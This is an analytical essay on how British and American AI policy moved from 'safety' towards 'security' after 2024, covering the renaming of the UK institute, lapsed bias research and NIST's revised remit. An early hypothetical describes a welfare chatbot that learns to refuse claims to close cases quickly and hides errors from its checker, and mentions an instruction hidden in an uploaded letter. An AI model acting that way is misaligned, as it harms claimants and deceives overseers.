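# Critiques of the security turn in AI policy from AI ethics and civil-liberties perspectives

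## What was the security turn, and who objected to it?

The security turn in AI policy is the shift, after 2024, towards treating the risks of artificial intelligence as matters of national security and crime. Governments had earlier described those risks far more broadly. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union called fairness, bias and privacy "critically important" and also warned of catastrophic harm from the most capable models. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute, a state body that tests advanced AI, the AI Security Institute. It announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The United States removed "safety" from the name of its own institute that June.

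AI ethics researchers and civil-liberties organisations objected to the security turn. Some feared that public bodies would stop looking into discrimination, labour problems and consumer harms. Others worried more that a focus on security tends to bring secrecy, surveillance, and close ties between the military and frontier AI companies (firms such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that build the most capable general-purpose models).

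### Safety, security and ethics

"AI safety" has a wide meaning and a narrow one, and much of the dispute depends on which one a speaker means. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) uses the wide meaning, defining AI safety as work to understand, prevent and reduce the harm that AI does. It counts accidents as well as deliberate harm, whether to one person or a whole nation, and includes physical, psychological, social and economic damage, so the definition covers almost anything that goes wrong with AI. In the narrow meaning, AI safety is work on severe harms from the most capable systems, including the danger that people lose control of them. Researchers also draw the boundary by method and type of system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers technical research on general-purpose AI and excludes policy research and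 single-purpose systems such as self-driving cars.

The meaning of "AI security" has changed. The officials who founded the British institute in 2023 used the term to mean protecting AI systems from attackers who might steal, damage or disrupt them. In policy since the turn, it has meant protecting the country and its citizens, often from people using AI. This includes work on threats from hostile actors and on AI capabilities relevant to weapons, cyberattack and crime.

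AI ethics is research and advocacy on discrimination, labour, privacy, accountability and concentrated power. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), the field took shape from the mid-2010s, as organisations began using AI systems, and its distinguishing habit is to start from the experience of the people a system affects.

Suppose a welfare office uses a chatbot to question people who claim benefits and recommend which claims to refuse. An AI ethics researcher would ask whether it turns down disabled people, or people with weak English, more often than others with equally good claims. The researcher would also ask whether refused claimants can find out why and appeal, and who is accountable for mistakes. They would probably ask, too, what happened to the clerks who used to do the job, and whether the office should be using a chatbot for this at all.

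An AI safety researcher, in the narrow sense, would focus more on the chatbot's behavior. If its developers rewarded it for closing cases quickly, it may have learned to do so by refusing people, and it may hide errors from the official who checks its work. A security engineer would try to make the chatbot approve a false claim by hiding an instruction in an uploaded doctor's letter, or try to extract other claimants' medical records from it. A security official would worry about gangs using such models to write thousands of false claims, and about whether the underlying model could help someone break into the office's computers.

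Safety and security specialists also assess risk differently. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out that accidents occur at fairly stable rates, so safety work can estimate them from past data. Attackers, however, look for rare failures. A fault that occurs by chance once in a million uses may work every time for someone who knows how to trigger it, so security specialists plan for the worst case. Qi and colleagues want both approaches, and they warn that using the terms loosely can let one drop out of policy without anyone deciding to drop it. They were concerned that security would get lost under the heading of safety, while the critics of 2025 were concerned that safety would get lost under the heading of security.

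If the chatbot misreads a claimant's payslips and refuses her honest application, nobody has attacked the system. Her case is central to AI ethics and falls within the British government's broad 2023 definition, but it hardly counts as a matter of AI security in either the old or the new sense. Security concerns do extend well beyond military and intelligence matters. The British announcement of 2025 named fraud and child sexual abuse, which do great damage to ordinary people. But each of those involves a wrongdoer other than the office that bought the system.

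### The quarrel before the turn

Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety disagreed well before governments adopted the language of security. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could escape human control and destroy humanity. AI ethics grew out of critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology. According to Roytburg and Miller, ethics researchers say attention to speculative catastrophes draws money and talent away from harms already happening, mostly to marginalised people. Safety researchers reply that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" are often too vague for an engineer to act on.

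The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, made the ethics side's case in *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in 2023. They noted that large AI companies were putting money into safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products. Britain had just committed £100 million to an AI taskforce, but they argued that the prevailing technical agenda could not answer the critical questions. Those questions required a sociotechnical approach, which studies a system together with the people and institutions around it. They wanted to keep the word "safety" but broaden what it covered.

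Others on the ethics side distrusted the word "safety" itself. On 1 November 2023 the US vice president, Kamala Harris, promised to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to vulnerable individuals. Brian Chen, policy director of the American research institute Data & Society, objected in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (2023) that even this broad definition tied policymaking to "safe AI".

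Some safety advocates wanted to divide AI safety into separate subjects. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, quoted Yudkowsky's view that "AI extinction risk and AI bias risk are different risks" and should have different names. Albergotti agreed, and compared a broad AI safety body to a workplace safety inspectorate that also had to prevent discrimination and retrain laid-off workers. Someone who attended a federal advisory committee's debate on the question that March feared that "AI safety" would become a synonym for what conservatives called "woke AI".

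Nelson answered that safety had always included a broad set of harms, and that the British institute was trying to narrow it to technical questions about future systems. That was too harsh, at least on paper, because the institute's 2023 founding document listed privacy harms, biased outputs and systemic discrimination among its early priorities for testing. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, officials promised to explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the complete loss of human control. The British remit included more of the ethics side's concerns than Nelson acknowledged, so that side had more to lose in 2025.

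Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one camp. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) had a language model sort 3,555 papers by how far each dealt with the other field. It placed 95.4 per cent under "disengagement". That figure is less bad than it sounds, since a paper on a technical measure of fairness has little reason to discuss AI escaping human control. Only 32 papers tried to discredit the other side. There were also attempts to bring the two sides together. Lazar, for example, helped organise a November 2023 meeting at Stanford University, which Stanford HAI described in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). Still, the two groups best placed to defend a broad public remit had mostly been working apart.

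### From Bletchley to December 2026

- 1–2 November 2023: Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and turns its Frontier AI Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute.
- 5 March 2024: Members of the US National AI Advisory Committee discuss what "AI safety" should include.
- 21–22 May 2024: South Korea and Britain co-host a second summit, in Seoul.
- 24 October 2024: President Joe Biden signs a national security memorandum on AI.
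- February 2025: France hosts the third summit, now called the AI Action Summit.
- 14 February 2025: Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, announces the AI Security Institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference.
- 3 June 2025: Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announces that the US AI Safety Institute will become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- June and July 2025: The Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, awards OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.
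- 3 February 2026: An international group of scientists publishes the 220-page *International AI Safety Report 2026*.
- February 2026: India hosts the AI Impact Summit.
- Early 2026: Anthropic and the Pentagon fall out over the terms on which the military may use Anthropic's models.
- 18–19 May 2026: More than 100 people from 13 countries attend the scientific meeting behind the 2026 Singapore Consensus.
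- December 2026: Britain's AI Security Institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government.

The Biden memorandum shows that the turn began before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. The scientists' 2026 report did not follow the governments and kept "safety" in its title. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, it sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, with labour-market effects in the last group. Lutnick's list for CAISI was shorter. According to the wording quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), the new centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and would also look into foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems.

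### Securitization

In a 1998 book, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitization, which explains how issues move into the realm of security. They treated "security" as a speech act, an utterance that performs an action, as a promise does. A speaker declares that something valuable, usually the state, faces a threat to its existence. Taureck (2006), in *Securitization theory and securitization studies*, quotes the book's wording of the message: "If we do not tackle this problem, everything else will be irrelevant". The speaker uses this threat to claim a right to measures that the ordinary rules would not allow. Making this case is only a securitizing move. The issue becomes securitized when an audience accepts the claim and the speaker can break free of those rules.

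E-IR's *Securitisation Theory*, a textbook introduction, gives France in November 2015 as a case of successful securitization. After the attacks in Paris, President François Hollande declared the country at war, ordered a state of emergency that gave the security forces controversial powers, and increased air strikes in Syria. Calling this securitization does not mean denying that the attacks happened or that the danger was real. Taureck stresses that the theory is a tool for tracing what talk of security does, and that whether a government ought to have talked that way is a separate question. Wæver regarded security as "a failure to deal with issues of normal politics" and favoured desecuritization, the return of an issue to ordinary public debate. Even so, a critic who shows that officials securitized AI would still have to show that doing so was wrong.

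The British renaming fits the 1998 standard for securitization poorly. Kyle's department spoke of chemical weapons and cyberattacks, but a new name and a new team on criminal misuse do not suspend any ordinary rules. The British founding document of 2023 had used more existential language, recording some experts' concern that humanity could lose control of advanced systems, with "potentially catastrophic and permanent consequences". Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, count such accounts of existential risk as securitizing moves. By that count, securitization would have begun in the safety period, and safety advocates would be partly responsible for it.

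Guo and Zhang also mapped which words appear near one another in policy texts from 2023 to 2025. In the American documents, the words closest to "safety" were "robustness" and "reliability", which are engineering terms rather than the language of emergency. Because the analysis pools all three years and includes Biden's 2023 executive order, it cannot show whether the language changed from one administration to the next.

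Some later scholars dropped the requirement of a dramatic break and look for securitization in the routine work of officials, such as databases, budgets and the criteria on a form. This looser version seems to me to suit AI better, because most of the evidence there consists of remits, contracts and procurement terms. It is also easier to satisfy, so anyone who uses it should explain specifically what the security label changed.

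### The critics

Eight organisations with different missions raised many of the objections. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that the Nuffield Foundation set up in 2018, studies how data and AI affect people and society. It had a particular stake in the British change because the government had said in 2023 that its own new institute's societal testing would build on the work of several organisations, including Ada Lovelace. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, is chiefly concerned with false and misleading information and the damage it does to public debate.

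The AI Now Institute in New York studies the power of large technology companies, including their power over workers. Its researchers Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West also criticize the security turn on national-security grounds, so their argument doesn't depend on concern for AI ethics. They argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that weaker risk thresholds, the levels of risk above which a system is unacceptable for use, compromise the national security they are supposed to serve.

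The civil-liberties groups worry mainly about the state. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has gone to court over constitutional rights since 1920, and free speech and protection from unlawful searches are among its oldest causes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), in San Francisco, defends privacy and free expression online. The Center for Democracy and Technology, in Washington, works on civil rights in digital policy, including how public agencies buy and use AI. The Brennan Center for Justice, at New York University's law school, has long pressed for legal limits on national-security powers. Privacy International, in London, investigates surveillance by governments and companies in many countries.

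The eight have different aims. Full Fact wants governments and platforms to do more about false information, while EFF has spent decades fighting laws that push platforms to take down lawful speech. Full Fact might welcome a public institute that studied misinformation again, but it might worry EFF. More generally, AI ethics researchers often want the state to do more about AI, while civil-liberties lawyers often want the state to use AI less, and both groups found something to dislike in the security turn.

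### The charges

Together, the critics make four charges, and some could be true without the others. For example, a government could drop bias from an institute's work without gaining any new power to watch people, and a company could sell to the military under terms that anyone can read.

- Narrowed remits: governments took bias, labour and consumer harms away from public bodies that had been examining them, or had promised to. What counts here is the wording of the remits before and after, what the staff went on doing, and whether another body picked up the work.
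- Secrecy: once AI is a security matter, officials can withhold test results, contracts and rules that they would otherwise have had to publish. The critics need to show that the security label, and not commercial confidentiality or plain habit, kept the information back.
- Surveillance: the turn gave police, immigration and intelligence agencies more AI tools, or weaker limits on them. Many of these agencies were buying such tools long before 2024, so the charge depends on what changed afterwards.
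- Defence alignment: military contracts bind frontier AI companies to the state's aims and wear down the companies' own limits on use. The evidence lies in the contract terms, and in what happens to a company that refuses them.

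## Did Britain's AI institute drop bias, and who works on it now?

Britain is the easiest place to test the charge of narrowed remits, because ministers there put the change in writing, although their two accounts don't agree. On 24 February 2025, ten days after the renaming, Peter Kyle wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee that scrutinises his department. Kyle (2025) told her that the institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". In a written statement to Parliament the same day, *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". He added that neither freedom of speech nor judging "what counts as bias and discrimination" was central to the team's work.

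The institute's researchers studied bias, published their results in February 2024, and then turned to other social questions about a year before Kyle changed the institute's name. Its publications don't fit very well with the letter, which suggests that the government was giving up work on bias, or with the statement, which suggests that there was no such work to give up.

### What ministers promised in 2023

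The UK government promised at the institute's launch to look into bias and misinformation, but the founding paper is stronger evidence that it planned to work on bias. The paper made societal impacts one of four areas for early testing, alongside dual-use capabilities (those that might help someone make a weapon or break into a network), the safety and security of the systems themselves, and loss of control. Under societal impacts, officials planned to test models for bias before and after release, partly by using incident reports. They also suggested that the institute might develop techniques for finding bias in training data.

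Bias was therefore in the institute's remit. Freedom of speech, the other subject Kyle ruled out, was not among the four areas. The nearest were manipulation and the effects of AI on democracy and trust in institutions. Ruling out a subject the institute had never been given is a little odd, and pairing it with bias makes bias look like a matter of political opinion. Kyle came close to saying so in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, where he said of the staff, "They are not politicians – nor should they be," and described them as scientists.

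This is partly right, because nobody can measure bias without first deciding what fair treatment would be. A bank's model might approve loans for equal shares of men and women, or for equal shares of the men and women who would repay. If the two groups repay at different rates, it usually can't do both. A civil servant who picks one of these is making a partly political choice. But a scientist can publish the size of a difference and let others argue about whether it is unfair. The institute's staff also make similar judgements all the time, such as how much emotional attachment to a chatbot is unhealthy.

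### The objections, and Hogarth's answer

Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, objected that "any attention to bias in AI applications has been explicitly cut out". Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* printed the fullest version of his statement, which is more measured than that line suggests. In it, Birtwistle called national security an essential duty of government and fast action on criminal misuse "laudable". He complained that ministers had promised to tackle a whole range of harms through the institute, and that it was now unclear whether they had any other plan for doing so. He also wanted someone to study the effects of AI on inequality, jobs and the environment.

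Birtwistle backed this up with the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, which found that AI systems can amplify social and political biases and cause discriminatory outcomes. Kyle had cited the same report in his letter to Onwurah, but for its warning that some risks might come from AI models themselves rather than from people misusing them. The institute provided the report's secretariat, so ministers almost certainly knew about the pages on bias.

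Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at Full Fact, called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations in AI development", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He argued that if the government stopped asking what data companies train their models on, it would leave decisions about training data to the most powerful internet platforms, out of democratic view. The AI Now Institute also objected to the renaming, but its statement concerned defence use.

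Kyle told Onwurah that the new name brought the institute "into line with public expectations", while Birtwistle thought the narrower focus was out of step with what the public wanted, but neither cited any polling.

Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, addressed the criticism before the critics spoke. In the UK government's press release announcing the new name, he said, "The Institute's focus from the start has been on security." Hogarth had led the institute and its predecessor since June 2023 and had signed regular progress reports, so readers can check his claim against what he reported at the time.

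### What the institute did before the renaming

The best evidence against Hogarth is his own staff's paper, *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (AI Safety Institute, 2024). It describes two pieces of research on bias that the institute had shown to ministers and others at the Bletchley summit. The first used newer models to repeat an earlier academic study of image generators. The researchers took the first twelve images that each model produced for each prompt, and found that picture quality had improved but the stereotypes remained. When asked for "a poor white person", the models sometimes still drew people with mostly non-white faces.

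For the second, the staff built a new test. They invented profiles of teenagers with various hobbies, school subjects and personalities, varying the teenager's sex and the parents' occupations. A language model, playing the teenager's friend, recommended a career. For a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents, it suggested becoming a diplomat 93 per cent of the time and a historian 4 per cent of the time. When the parents were less affluent, the figures were 13 per cent and 74 per cent. The researchers chose careers because bad career advice could cost someone money.

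An AI ethics researcher might have designed that experiment, which had nothing to do with hackers, weapons or crime. The institute presented it within its first days, so "from the start" can't be right, although the staff did warn that the Bletchley material was meant to illustrate risks to a broad audience and was not a robust evaluation.

Hogarth's account of what came next is better supported. The staff ended their account of the bias work by saying they would now concentrate on "psychological and epistemic impacts", meaning what AI does to people's feelings and beliefs. *Third progress report* (Hogarth, 2024), published the same week, kept societal impacts as one of four areas of testing but described it without mentioning bias. The area now covered how talking to AI systems affects people and what people use them for. Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford,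 would lead the work. Hogarth also reported that Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist known for her work on algorithmic bias, would not stay on as a research director, partly because she had other projects. A team led by a cognitive neuroscientist was more likely to study persuasion than discrimination, though I wouldn't read too much into one appointment.

That May, the institute released its first technical results on publicly available models. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) says they covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems, but not impacts on society. The advisory board included the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the deputy national security adviser. In *Our First Year*, published in November 2024, the institute's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, looked back on sixteen model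 evaluations and wrote that they focused on "the gravest of risks which are the sober responsibility of governments". They still listed impacts on society among their tests, but did not mention bias.

Birtwistle was therefore right that ministers were withdrawing a commitment they had made, but there was very little bias research left for Kyle to stop. The work had lapsed under a Conservative government, while the institute still had "safety" in its name, so it is hard to blame the change to "security" for its disappearance. The renaming in February 2025 made this neglect official policy. Until then, outsiders could quote the founding paper and ask where the bias tests were, but now the institute's answer was that it didn't do them.

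The new name did not force ministers to exclude bias either. Kyle kept loss of control in the remit, although an AI system can escape its developers' control without a hostile state or criminal being involved. If "security" covers that, ministers could also have included models that treat people worse because of their race or class, at least where the government itself relies on those models.

### Was bias handled elsewhere?

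This would matter little if another part of government were responsible for work on bias. Kyle told Parliament that his department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), addressed bias "in other places", naming the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance. AI assurance means methods of checking that an AI system does what it should and of showing this to others.

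The Fairness Innovation Challenge was a single grant competition that opened on 16 October 2023, before the institute existed, and closed to applicants on 13 December. Innovate UK's *Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2023) allowed each project up to £130,000 and required the winners to finish by 31 March 2025. When Kyle cited the competition to Onwurah, applications had been closed for fourteen months and the funded projects had five weeks left to run. The total budget was a little over £465,000, less than half of one per cent of the £100 million the government had committed when it launched the institute's predecessor.

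The four winners did some good work with the money, as DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025) shows. Coefficient Systems, a small company, tested whether language models discriminate when they screen job applicants. It wrote sets of eight CVs that differed only in the applicant's name, and had nine models rank them for four jobs, 200 times per job for each model. The models showed racial and gender bias, but not always in the same direction. One model favoured Black candidates and women for a human resources job, but Asian candidates and men for a senior software engineering job, so an employer who tested it on only one of those jobs would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

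King's College London examined a model that predicts cardiac arrest among hospital patients. Using more than 10,000 patient records, the team found that the model performed worse for people with short medical histories, including younger patients and emergency admissions. Women were also under-represented in the data. The researchers changed the model's design and built clinical guidelines into it. It then performed steadily across long and short records, and clinicians agreed with it about 90 per cent of the time in test cases. The Open University found varying levels of gender and disability bias in a system that flags students who may need help.

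DSIT concluded that all four projects had detected some bias. That slightly overstates the result from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Its team tested a model that judges the tone of financial news and found no significant disparity between texts about richer and poorer parts of the world, though the model was inconsistent in other ways. Even so, the four projects' findings hardly suggest that bias was under control. Officials published the findings in December 2025 and called them "a strong foundation for future work", but their conclusion did not mention a second round of funding.

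A competition also differs in kind from a testing body. Coefficient's results apply to nine models, and companies release new ones every few months. The team published a free toolkit for running similar tests, but developers don't have to use it.

Kyle's other example, AI assurance, had recently lost its home. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which the government set up in 2018, had made bias a core part of its work from the beginning and had created the Fairness Innovation Challenge. It later became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. On 22 January 2025, a month before Kyle's letter, its staff announced in the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) that DSIT was dividing the unit up:

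- The Government Digital Service, which runs the state's shared digital systems, took the work on responsible use of AI in the public sector and on algorithmic transparency.
- The new AI Opportunities Unit took AI assurance in the wider economy.
- The Digital Inclusion team took research on public attitudes.

Both of the "other places" came from a unit that Kyle's department had just broken up. Breaking up the unit did not necessarily end its work, since the staff moved with their subjects. DSIT argued that specialists would have more influence if they sat beside the people introducing AI. In October 2025 a minister, Murray (2025), gave Parliament the same list of destinations, so the department was keeping to its plan. But the list has no entry for bias or fairness. The people who help companies check their AI systems also now belong to a unit that exists to get more AI into use, and those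 two aims could conflict.

In 2026 DSIT also changed its approach to the Data and AI Ethics Framework, which tells public bodies how to use data and AI responsibly. Ian Murray told Onwurah's committee that the department was "refocusing" the framework into the National Data Library, a programme worth more than £100 million for making public-sector data easier to use. According to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026), the guidance stayed online, but Murray said that DSIT was "now prioritising the practical use of data for the common good". He explained that the department needed the effort to replace failing old computer systems, and that people without a safety net suffer most when those systems break down. That is a fair point, which an AI ethics researcher might also make, but it also confirms that ethics guidance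 had become something to cut back on.

Murray said, however, that the mandatory rollout of the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard would continue. The standard requires central government bodies to publish records of the algorithmic tools they use, explaining what each is for and how it works. A rejected applicant can learn from such a record that an algorithm had a part in the decision, but not whether the algorithm is fair. The standard doesn't cover private employers or banks.

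Two bodies that Kyle's letter didn't mention provide the strongest support for the claim that others deal with bias. The Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces the Equality Act 2010, which forbids discrimination based on characteristics such as sex, race and disability, whether or not a computer is involved. The Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law. Both advised the four teams in the Fairness Innovation Challenge and told DSIT that they would continue to work on AI. The commission said it would press for openness about where organisations use AI and challenge uses that it considers incompatible with equality or human rights law. The Information Commissioner's Office was working on automated decisions, among other things. Developers need some information about race to check a system for racial bias, and the office reassured them that the extra legal conditions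 on sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, need not stop them from using such data where it is essential.

These regulators would help the refused claimant in the earlier welfare office example more than the institute ever would have. If the office's chatbot discriminated against disabled people, the Equality Act would apply, and the claimant would have rights over how the office had used her data. But she would first have to suspect that something was wrong. Regulators of this sort mostly deal with particular organisations and breaches of the law. Neither has the job of testing each new general-purpose model for bias before thousands of organisations build it into their own systems. The 2023 founding paper had given that job to the institute, and none of the arrangements ministers cited in 2025 replaced it.

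### What the renamed institute still studies

The AI Security Institute continued to do social research after the renaming. In the summer of 2025, its *Navigating the uncharted* described a new Societal Resilience Team. The team's first four priorities were overreliance on AI in critical services such as energy grids, emotional dependence on chatbots, fraud and other crime, and instability in financial markets. It also planned to monitor the labour market, education, health care and justice. Bias was not a priority, and it doesn't appear in any title or summary in the institute's list of posts from the renaming to October 2026. Most of those posts concern cyberattacks, safeguards and the control of AI systems.

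Misinformation, the other "social harm" that ministers had named in 2023, has received more attention than bias. The institute has studied whether chatbots misinform voters. According to the summary in techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, using AI may not increase belief in misinformation any more than searching the internet does. The way officials classified the two subjects in the institute's founding paper may help explain the difference in attention. They listed persuasion and disinformation among the dual-use capabilities that would interest a hostile state, and manipulation under societal impacts, but they listed bias only under societal impacts.

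*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Several of its authors, including Summerfield, work at the institute, which also paid for the research.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 and then discussed it by text message with either an AI model or a person, without being told which. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Afterwards the participant rated the proposal again, and the researchers compared the change with that of a control group who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

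The AI models moved opinion further than every group of human persuaders. Their lead was 8.2 percentage points over 132 ordinary members of the public, 5.6 over the 87 best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, 5.9 over 19 professional canvassers and 4.6 over 56 elite debaters. The debaters, four of whom were world champions, chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

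Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap. They gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This made no statistically significant difference to how persuasive they were. But when the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 50 words, sent after about a minute and a half, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says, since it normally made around 37 checkable factual claims in a conversation and only about 12 under the restriction. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants were largely unable to tell them apart, which is highly relevant to the work of Dudfield and his colleagues at Full Fact.

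In the fourth experiment, participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

These effects mostly wore off. When the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants in the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new donation. The participants were also paid volunteers who had agreed to a long written conversation with a stranger, which is more attention than most campaigners get. The results are weak evidence about the effect of a friend's advice or a conversation on the doorstep.

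The AI Security Institute has a clear reason to fund research on AI persuasion. Fraudsters and foreign governments would both want to use persuasive AI, and Hackenburg and colleagues mention scams and disinformation among the dangers. The security case for studying emotional dependence is less obvious, since a person can become too attached to a chatbot without any enemy or criminal being involved, but the institute has made it a priority. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it reported that over a third of people in Britain had used AI for emotional support or social interaction, based on a survey of 2,028 people, and that it was running randomised trials to measure emotional dependence. The researchers also looked at an online forum for users of CharacterAI, an app that offers artificial companions. Negative posts jumped whenever the service went down, and some users described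 what sounded like withdrawal.

The institute has even given a major grant to the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, led by the prominent AI ethics researcher Abeba Birhane. According to Trinity College Dublin's *AI companions*, the lab will examine how the makers of companion apps design them to shape users' feelings and behaviour.

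## What did the United States take out of its AI testing and standards work?

American officials cut fairness from their AI research programme about three months before they gave the AI Safety Institute its security remit. They were trying to rid AI of what they called "ideological bias", a reason the British government never gave. The changes took place at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. The Trump administration set out to change NIST's widely known guide to managing AI's risks, the AI Safety Institute it housed, and the consortium of outside organisations it ran to help work out how to test AI.

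### The consortium's list of subjects

NIST founded the consortium with a broad view of AI testing. In its call for members, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), the agency asked for expertise in seventeen areas, including AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness. It also wanted guidance and tools for authenticating digital content, for example to check whether a photograph was real. Each member had to sign a research agreement with NIST.

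In March 2025, two months after Donald Trump returned to office, the institute sent members a revised agreement. According to press reports, the new version left out "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness", along with work on labelling synthetic content, and added the aim of "reducing ideological bias". NIST gives its template agreement to qualifying applicants but doesn't print it in its public notices, so outsiders can't easily check the wording. But in April 2025, *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported that the president's directive against "ideological bias" had begun to reach government scientists and their partners. The same three subjects are now missing from NIST's website.

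The current list of expertise, which NIST updated in October 2026, has eleven areas. It says "super intelligence" where the old one said "AI", because the administration now uses that term for AI in general. Otherwise the differences from 2023 are these:

- Removed: AI safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, AI fairness, AI red teaming, human-AI teaming and interaction, and socio-technical methodologies.
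- Added: security vulnerabilities.
- Kept: data, measurement, governance, design, deployment, testing methods, explainability, workforce skills, psychometrics and economic analysis.

NIST did not simply swap ethics for security. It also dropped red teaming, a standard security practice in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, though the phrase "security vulnerabilities" may cover some of that work. It kept workforce skills and economic analysis, which have more to do with jobs than with hostile states.

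The work on synthetic content seems to have survived in part. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* reports that Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, said in March 2024 that it would focus on watermarking, which marks AI-made content so that people can recognize it. Two years later, the consortium's new focus areas included authenticating digital content, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026). NIST has also written guidance on testing deepfake detectors for forensic use, which recommends testing them on evidence such as poor-quality surveillance footage. This guidance will be more useful to investigators who doubt a video than to people who come across a fake one online.

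### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

A few days before they renamed the institute, officials apparently still meant to keep the word "safety" in its name. At the end of May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that an early draft of the press release gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before. On 3 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the new name as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

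The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described the new centre's work. CAISI would be industry's main point of contact in the government and would make voluntary agreements with AI developers. It would lead unclassified tests of capabilities that might threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for backdoors (hidden ways into a system) in foreign models, and develop testing methods with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and others. Abroad, it would "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies".

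Lutnick's department gave only security risks as examples of "demonstrable" AI risks, and did not mention discrimination, privacy or harm to workers. Demonstrability can't explain that choice, because discrimination is one of the easier AI risks to demonstrate, as Coefficient's CV tests in Britain showed. It is much harder to show that a chatbot would help an amateur make a chemical weapon, because letting an amateur try would be unsafe.

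Some observers thought little had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. This is a reasonable description of the model testing, since OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let the AI Safety Institute evaluate their major models, and CAISI was to go on making such agreements.

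In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (2025), Serena Oduro, a policy manager at Data & Society, described a bigger change. She pointed out that the old institute was supposed to work with universities and civil society as well as companies, while CAISI was there for industry. But she wrote that getting those groups' concerns into NIST's work had been "an uphill battle" under Joe Biden, "with bias and discrimination often inadequately addressed". The 2023 list of expertise therefore probably makes the fairness work look more substantial than it was.

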